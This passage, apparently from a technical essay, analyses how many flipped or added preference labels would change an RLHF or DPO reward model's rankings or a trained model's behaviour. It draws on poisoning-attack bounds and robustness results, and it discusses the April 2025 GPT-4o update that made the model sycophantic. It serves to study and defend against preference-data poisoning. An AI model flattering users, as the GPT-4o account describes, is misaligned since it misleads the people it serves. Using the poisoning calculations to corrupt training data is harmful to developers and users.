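For the last two rules, the developer has to choose one set of tasks that overcomes every rival at once. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, as it is for instant-runoff elections. Standard optimisation software could still solve the real cases exactly, because each task contributes a fixed amount towards overtaking each rival, whichever other tasks the developer chooses.

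Gordienko and colleagues computed the margin for all 22 models in their MMLU data and all 4,507 in their BIG-Bench Hard data. MMLU is a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is one covering 24 reasoning tasks.

| Rule | Median tasks needed, MMLU | Median tasks needed, BIG-Bench Hard | Models needing at most five tasks, MMLU | Models needing at most five tasks, BIG-Bench Hard |
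|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 | 12 | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 5% | 0.49% |

Changing the rule can nearly triple the median margin, even with the same test scores. But the median describes a typical model, which starts far from the top. The last two columns are more informative about the models that might take first place, and there the mean win rate no longer has a clear advantage. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 22 models could reach the top with five tasks or fewer under the mean win rate, and about 15 under pairwise majority. Both figures are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed.

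The Borda count thus looks robust here, though Fleisig and colleagues found it easy to exploit. Gordienko and colleagues let a developer only raise one model on whole tasks, while Fleisig and colleagues let people submit votes about any pair of models. A voting rule's robustness depends on which changes someone can make to its input.

### Proving that a number of flips is too small

Training a model doesn't produce such simple sums, but a useful part of the calculation stays fixed when the policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves lower bounds for DPO with this kind of policy.

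Each comparison pushes the weights towards the answer that the labeller chose. Write v for the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's features, and let p be the chance that the current fit gives to the recorded choice. The push is then β(1 − p)v, where β is DPO's pull towards the starting model, the inverse of the tilt strength. If someone reverses the label, the same comparison pushes the other way by βpv. The total change is

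β(1 − p)v + βpv = βv

The chance p cancels, so flipping a label shifts the training gradient, which is the sum of all the pushes, by the same vector at every stage of training. This is not true in a practical network, because the features change as the model learns.

Suppose now that someone wants training to end at a particular target policy. Training can settle there only if all the pushes cancel out at that point. With the original labels they leave some net push g, and the flips have to cancel it. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that each answer's feature vector has length at most 1. The difference v then has length at most 2, and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. The number of flips k must satisfy

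k ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If g has length 4 and β is 0.1, at least 4/0.2 = 20 flips are necessary.

That number assumes that every flip can push in exactly the right direction. Real comparisons concern different things, so their shifts point in different directions and partly go to waste. The coherence μ measures how similar the directions can be. It is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between the shifts of any two comparisons, so it is 0 if all are at right angles and 1 if some pair lies along the same line. When no shift is longer than B, the sum of k shifts has a squared length of at most B²(k + μk(k − 1)). The flips can cancel g only if

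‖g‖² ≤ B²(k + μk(k − 1))

In the same case, with B = 0.2, we can set the coherence to 0.2, which is about the value in Yang and colleagues' synthetic data. Dividing both sides by B² leaves 400 on the left. The right side is 42 + 0.2 × 42 × 41 = 386.4 with 42 flips, which is too small, and 404.2 with 43, which is enough. At least 43 flips are therefore necessary, more than twice the first bound of 20. The bound would range from 400 at a coherence of 0 to 20 at a coherence of 1.

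The last case may be common. The coherence depends on the most similar pair in the dataset, so two comparisons with the same difference in features raise it to 1, however varied the rest are. Yang and colleagues give another bound that doesn't depend on a single pair. It uses the spectral norm of the shifts, which limits how strongly the shifts can combine in any one direction. If that norm were 0.5 here, the bound would be (4/0.5)² = 64 flips.

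These certificates hold against every possible choice of labels, including choices that no known method would find. They don't show that 43 flips would be enough to reach the target, which may take more flips or be impossible with any number.

### From one target policy to a behaviour

Each of these bounds applies to one target policy, but a developer usually wants to protect a behaviour that many policies would lack. The three-answer example shows the difference. In a reward model with a separate score for each answer, as in log-linear DPO, reversing one comparison shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, which here has length √2.

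One possible target exchanges the scores of A and B, so that A has 0.88, B has 0.59 and C has 0. Those scores predict 128 wins for A and 107 for B, but in the labels A has 107 wins and B has 128. The predictions are each wrong by 21 wins, so the net push has length √(21² + 21²), or about 29.7. Cancelling it takes at least 29.7/√2 = 21 reversals. The certificate is correct, and 21 reversals would produce exactly those scores, but A already comes first after 11.

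To protect B's first place, a certificate has to cover every set of scores that puts A level with B or above it:

- Any such scores predict at least as many wins for A as for B.
- The labels give B 21 more wins than A, so the errors in the two predictions differ by at least 21.
- A push whose two parts differ by 21 has length at least 21/√2, or about 14.8.
- Cancelling it takes at least 14.8/√2 = 10.5 reversals, which means 11.

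The lower bound now equals the upper bound, and the margin of 11 is exact.

Finding this minimum was easy because the 300 comparisons were spread evenly over three pairs. With thousands of features and uneven data, it would require searching all the policies that lack the behaviour for the one with the smallest net push. An incomplete search could miss the minimum, and the resulting number would no longer be a certificate. The minimum may also be small, because the net push is zero at the policy that training on the original labels produces. If the behaviour barely holds there, policies without it are close by, and flipping only a few labels would produce one.

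Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their Trim-K method that covers every set of up to K flips, so it does not require choosing a target. The guarantee limits how far training can drift, which in principle protects a behaviour. If one answer's score leads another's by more than the gap between them can change, that answer stays ahead.

This guarantee is weak, however. Suppose a dataset the size of their main experiment has 160,000 comparisons and 384 features, with β = 1 and every feature difference of length 1. The limit on how far the weights can move depends on how sharply the loss rises in the least well-measured direction. Even if the data measured all 384 directions equally well, the guarantee would protect a score gap of 1 against only 34 flips, or 0.02% of the labels. At that gap, the policy gives one answer 2.7 times as often as the other, which is a clear preference. The true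 margin could be thousands of flips, but this proof can't establish that.

### Adding comparisons instead of reversing them

Someone who can't alter stored labels may still be able to add new ones. Experiments before 2025 had shown that corrupted preference data could change how language models behave, but there was no theory of how much corrupted data was needed. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how many added comparisons would bring training close to a chosen policy.

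Their upper bounds give an amount of added data that would be enough, and this amount grows in proportion to the existing dataset. Under a linear reward model, for example, with 1,000 existing comparisons, a regularisation strength of 1 and target weights of length 1, the bound is 7,186 added comparisons, over seven times the original data. Later work, including Yang, Xu and Lai's, cites these bounds as showing that the added data must grow too, but an upper bound can't show that, because a smaller amount might also be enough.

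By contrast, the lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO falls as the existing dataset grows. It is the number of comparisons necessary when there is no other data, minus the size of the existing dataset. If the target's weights are 10 units from the starting model's, with zero tolerance and a regularisation strength of 1, 360 comparisons are necessary when there is no other data. The bound is therefore 260 with 100 existing comparisons, while with 1,000 it is negative and rules nothing out.

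The argument from Yang, Xu and Lai's norm bound shows that the minimum number of added comparisons needed to reach a fixed target in log-linear DPO grows with the dataset. Each added comparison pushes the weights by less than 2β, whatever its content, so the number of additions must be at least ‖g‖/(2β). If the dataset doubles while its proportions stay the same, the net push from its labels at the target doubles, and so does this minimum, apart from a constant term for regularisation.

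The share of the data can stay the same, though, as it does when the three-answer example grows tenfold. Whether a larger dataset makes an attack harder depends on how someone gains access. A larger dataset dilutes the labels from a person with a few accounts on a labelling platform, because that person can contribute only a fixed number. If a vendor supplies a fixed percentage of the labels, or a faulty script affects a fixed percentage, the number of labels involved grows with the dataset.

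### Reward models trained on real data

A brief search of the literature found no exact margin for a reward model trained on real human comparisons. The available evidence is mostly loose upper bounds from experiments that corrupt labels. In Wu's experiment, for instance, swapping a random 10% of the labels (about 16,000) changed how the smaller reward model ordered roughly one test pair in nine. Wu did not choose the swaps to affect any particular pair, so the smallest number needed to reverse one of those pairs is probably far lower.

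Even that upper bound depends on random choices made in training a neural network, such as the order of the examples. Two runs on identical labels can rank a close pair differently. The margin for that pair is then zero in the sense that the ranking can change without altering any label, and undefined in the sense that the labels alone don't determine a ranking. To measure a margin, a researcher would first have to fix the random choices or define the result as the ranking that most runs produce. Elections avoid this problem because counting the same ballots under the same rules gives the same winner, apart from ties that officials break by lot.

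A linear reward model on top of a frozen network would be easier to start with. With a small penalty on large weights, it has a single best fit, regardless of the order of the data. Influence scores and an exact refit would give an upper bound for any pair of answers in seconds or minutes. Yang, Xu and Lai show that each reversed label also shifts the gradient of such a model by a fixed vector, so we could get a lower bound if someone can find the smallest net push among all the weights that reverse the pair. For a fully trained network, the shift from each flip depends on the current weights, and Yang and colleagues leave guarantees beyond the log-linear case to future work.

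## Whether a margin in the data carries over to the model's behaviour

Reward scores are an intermediate step between the preference data and the answers users see. Those answers also depend on the starting model, how strongly training optimises for reward, and how the reward model scores answers that no labeller compared. Sceptics of data margins can cite all of these factors. Defenders can reply that labels do change models, often in a direction predictable from the data.

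### From a higher score to a likelier answer

In the example of A, B and C, reversing 11 of the 300 comparisons gives A the highest score. Whether the model then gives A more often than B depends on where it started. By the policy formula, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where β is the tilt strength. If the starting model gives B three times as often as A, A becomes the likelier answer only when

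β × (r(A) − r(B)) > ln 3, or about 1.10

The number of reversals this takes at a tilt strength of 1 follows in three steps:

- A's score must exceed B's by 1.10. With that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B 75 times in 100.
- Reversing comparisons between A and B leaves C's 65 wins alone, so the fitted scores must still predict 65 wins for C. With C at 0, the only scores that do this are 1.33 for A and 0.24 for B.
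- Those scores predict 75 wins for A over B and 79.1 over C, or 154.1 in all. A has 107, so it needs 47.1 more, which means 48 reversals.

B has only 48 wins over A, so all of them would have to be reversed. At a tilt strength of 5, the required gap is only 0.22. The scores are then 0.84 for A and 0.62 for B, which predict 125.4 wins for A, so 19 reversals are enough. Reversing comparisons that involve C closes the gap more slowly, so these are the true margins for any mix of reversals.

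The table gives the number of reversals that make A likelier than B.

| Tilt strength | Starting model favours B 3 to 1 | Starting model favours neither | Starting model favours A 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

The margin of 11 in the data is also the margin for the behaviour only if the starting model gives A and B equally often. The two margins get closer as the tilt strength grows, because the labels then have more influence relative to the starting model. In the top right cell, the trained model gives A more than twice as often as B, although the reward model scores B higher. Making B the more likely answer there would take 27 reversals in B's favour.

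Behaviour can also change a lot before the more likely answer changes. Suppose the starting model gives all three answers equally often. At a tilt strength of 10, five reversals raise A's share from 5% to 18%, although B still has the higher score. At a tilt strength of 1, however, all eleven reversals raise it only from 35% to 41%. A developer who cares how often the model gives an answer should count how many changes to the data it takes to move that frequency past a chosen limit.

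Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe the extreme case, in which training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two answers are almost tied, a tiny shift in the labels switches the model from always giving one to always giving the other. They propose a policy that gives each answer a probability roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. In the example, exact proportionality would give A 52%, B 43% and C 5%, and if one labeller changed their first choice, one percentage point would move from one answer to another. Those shares can't be calculated exactly from pairwise totals, so the method uses the range of shares that could have produced the totals.

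### How shared parameters can overrule everyone

The calculation above gives each answer its own score, but a practical reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Because of this sharing, a linear reward model (a weighted sum of features) can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues proved this for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses.

In a constructed example, 100 labellers each compare four answers in all six possible pairs. Of these, 80 labellers care only about detail and 20 care only about brevity.

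| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| E | 11 | 70 | −0.06 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 0.71 |
| G | 50 | 10 | 1.77 |

E is both more detailed and briefer than D, so all hundred labellers prefer it. In each of the other five pairs, the more detailed answer wins 80–20. Yet the best linear fit gives D a higher score than E.

The comparisons with F and G cause this. Both beat D by 80–20, although G is 40 points more detailed than D and F only 10. A weight on detail alone can't account for both results. F is also much less brief than D, so a negative weight on brevity raises F's score relative to D's. The fitted weights are about +0.032 for each point of detail and −0.010 for each point of brevity. E's extra point of detail therefore raises its score by 0.03, and its ten extra points of brevity lower it by 0.10.

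With a separate score for each answer, E would have 140 wins to D's 40, and it would take 51 reversals to put D ahead. With the linear model, D is ahead without any reversals, so a margin calculated from the vote totals would wrongly suggest that E is safely ahead.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority verdicts must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. They construct a voting rule that avoids this, but it doesn't use the usual method of minimising a loss.

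Hollender and Kraiczy looked for a remedy that keeps ordinary training. They explain that the failure occurs because the reward model can't fit every comparison fully, and the comparisons that influence the fit most are those whose feature differences are large or point in common directions. The step from D to E is small, so it has little influence. More flexible reward models can still fail in this way.

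Changing the data works better, at least in theory. If the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, then under Hollender and Kraiczy's assumptions a linear reward model scores one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it, even for pairs outside the training data. The model can still give the lower score to the answer a majority prefers. Real answers don't vary so evenly, since a longer answer usually has more detail, so a developer could only approach this condition by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

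No one knows how often the failure affects real models. A large network has far more freedom than a model with two weights, and a hundred labellers rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one answer can easily be better than another on all of them.

### Near-copies of the same answer

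The reward model can also change depending on which answers the developer happened to include, as when adding a clumsier paraphrase of A put A ahead of B. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit is not guaranteed to prevent this. They want a sufficiently close copy to get nearly the same score as the original and to leave all other scores nearly unchanged.

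Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the developer adds a near-copy of an answer, the original and the copy share roughly the weight the original had alone.

In the example, suppose A, B and C each had a weight of one third, and A now splits its third equally with the paraphrase. The weighted fit ranks answers by their weighted share of wins, counting a meeting with itself as half a win. For A, this is

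(1/6 × 0.70) + (1/6 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 0.52) + (1/3 × 0.55) = 0.557

The four terms are for the paraphrase, A itself, B and C. The same calculation gives B 0.593, exactly as before the paraphrase was added, so B stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model simulated three kinds of labeller, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, each topic's score was about the same in both datasets.

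The case study shows that near-copies can matter, but not how often they do. The proof also requires many comparisons of every pair. A measure of closeness can mislead, because two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close by a measure of wording but opposite in meaning.

### Scores for answers nobody compared

Most of what a deployed model writes never appeared in a comparison. Pukdee and colleagues studied what determines whether a reward model ranks new pairs correctly. One factor is the gap between the two answers' true scores, since an estimate gets the order right whenever its error is smaller than that gap. They call this gap a margin, but it is a difference in score, not a count of labels. The other factor is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons determine the scores of the answers that matter in use.

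For any two scoring functions the reward model could learn, we can divide how much they differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on the answers of interest. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is close to zero, some functions that would rank new answers very differently are hard to distinguish using the training data.

If A, B and C have equal numbers of comparisons per pair, connectivity is 3. If 98% of the comparisons were between A and B, with 1% for each of the other pairs, it would fall to 0.09. The data could then provide a very precise estimate of the preference between A and B but little information about C.

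Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested all four models on general instructions from UltraFeedback, using labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
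| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Together, the two measures account for the broad pattern. The safety datasets have large gaps but poor connectivity to general instructions, and they do worst. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and it does best. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule. HH-RLHF is ahead of PKU-SafeRLHF on both measures but slightly behind on accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used its own kind of prompt. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

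Connectivity is most useful as a warning. A developer might find that it takes thousands of reversals to change a ranking among the training answers, but low connectivity would show that this number is weak evidence of how the model will behave on users' prompts.

### What the reward model had before the first label

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and what it learned from ordinary text affects its scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama scored words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", relatively higher. One developer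 had trained both kinds of model on the same preference data.

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the underlying language model. The difference between the models was largest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, the Llama and Gemma models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to become close. Models from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

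Changing the base model changed the scores even though the labels stayed the same. A margin in the data can't reflect this effect because it counts only changes to the labels. The starting model's tendencies can also affect behaviour both through the reward model and through the policy formula.

These tests used single words, but most people ask chatbots for longer answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several words. Their own study measured scores rather than the behaviour of models trained on them, so the size of the effect on ordinary conversations is unknown. Their result also gives some support to the other side of the dispute, since more comparisons reduced the Llama–Gemma difference.

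### Reading a dataset for the traits it rewards

A useful link between data and behaviour is easiest to defend for broad traits. A developer may be unable to predict which of two answers a model will give to a particular prompt, but can still learn that the data consistently favours, say, informal answers.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of reading. The method converts both answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then breaks the difference into 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

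The features recover about two thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. They also show that popular datasets favour conflicting behaviour. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request reduces an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request reduces it by 14 points. If a developer mixes the two datasets, how the model treats such requests will depend partly on the mix.

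Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, choosing pairs where people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the right answer on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the right answer on 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects stayed about the same. So lifting this reward model above guessing on safety takes at most 1,000 reversals. Unlike most margins in the example, this one concerns a trait a developer would care about.

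That experiment stopped at the reward model. Others have measured how changed labels affect a trained policy. In Luo and colleagues' tests, for example, plain DPO did worse as the flip rate rose. Labels clearly affect behaviour, but it is harder to predict which behaviour they will affect.

A choice between two answers doesn't show which difference decided it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model, however, treats every difference in its features as a possible reason. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues examined, answers that mention sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The labellers were mostly centrist or left-leaning, so they probably rejected these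 answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas built a system that lets people correct its guesses about what they value. After each choice, it shows the person a few guesses in plain language, which they can edit. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, restricting the preference model to named traits improved its predictions of new choices, and people's edits improved them further. Chatbot answers seem harder to describe with named traits, which captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

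### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real feedback can lead to behaviour that the developer didn't want, as happened with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

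Nothing in this account suggests that the ratings were false, so the stored ratings could have passed an audit against users' clicks. The margin within the ratings might well have been large, since ChatGPT had many users. The outcome depended on the ratings' weight relative to the other signals.

A developer could also calculate a margin for the weight given to user ratings. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when 2w > 1 − w, or when w is above one third. Raising the weight from 30% to 35% would therefore reverse the result without changing any labels. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment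 and made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI tested the model's behaviour before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. The user trial had the same weakness as the training signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to stop a release.

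### Testing the behaviour directly

A behavioural test of the finished model measures the combined effect of the labels, the starting model, the shared parameters, the weights on different signals and the other stages of training, and it requires no theory of how they interact. If 299 answers to randomly drawn prompts contain no flattery, a tester can rule out a flattery rate of 1% or more at the 5% significance level, whatever caused the behaviour. Counting labels cannot establish this, so one could argue that developers should ignore margins and test the finished model instead.

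The test result covers only the kinds of prompt and fault that the tester chose, as OpenAI's experience shows. The preference data can help testers choose, because a trait that stands out in the labels is a good candidate for a test. For example, someone who had seen how strongly LMArena's voters dislike refusals would know to check whether a model trained on their votes still refuses dangerous requests.

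A behavioural test also cannot show whether human preferences support what the model does. A model that gives B 95% of the time would get the same test result whether a hundred labellers had supplied the comparisons, a faulty script had reversed eleven of them, or the developer had invented them all. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the labels. A developer can also use a margin before training to identify a close result that one vendor or a handful of accounts could have decided.

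Some researchers now check predictions from a model's training data against the trained model's behaviour. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests ways of predicting unintended behaviour before training, using datasets designed to create biases about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an auditor reads a training dataset and predicts how it will affect a model. A grader then compares the prediction with the known effect and with the trained model's answers. These datasets contain examples to imitate or learn from rather than people's votes between answers, but the same procedure would work for preference data.

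The most direct way to measure a margin for behaviour is to change some labels, retrain and see whether the model acts differently. Each comparison needs several runs, because training twice on identical labels can give different models. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) used a suitable design in an exploratory study of how often a model refuses requests. It trained Gemma-4-12B by DPO five times on each of two versions of the labels and paired the runs that shared a random seed.

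The smallest effect a developer could detect with five such pairs depends on how much the differences vary by chance. If their standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the average. A developer could define the margin as the smallest number of changed labels that moves the refusal rate by more than 2.5 points. Testing each set of labels would take five more training runs, so in practice this method would give only an upper bound on the margin.
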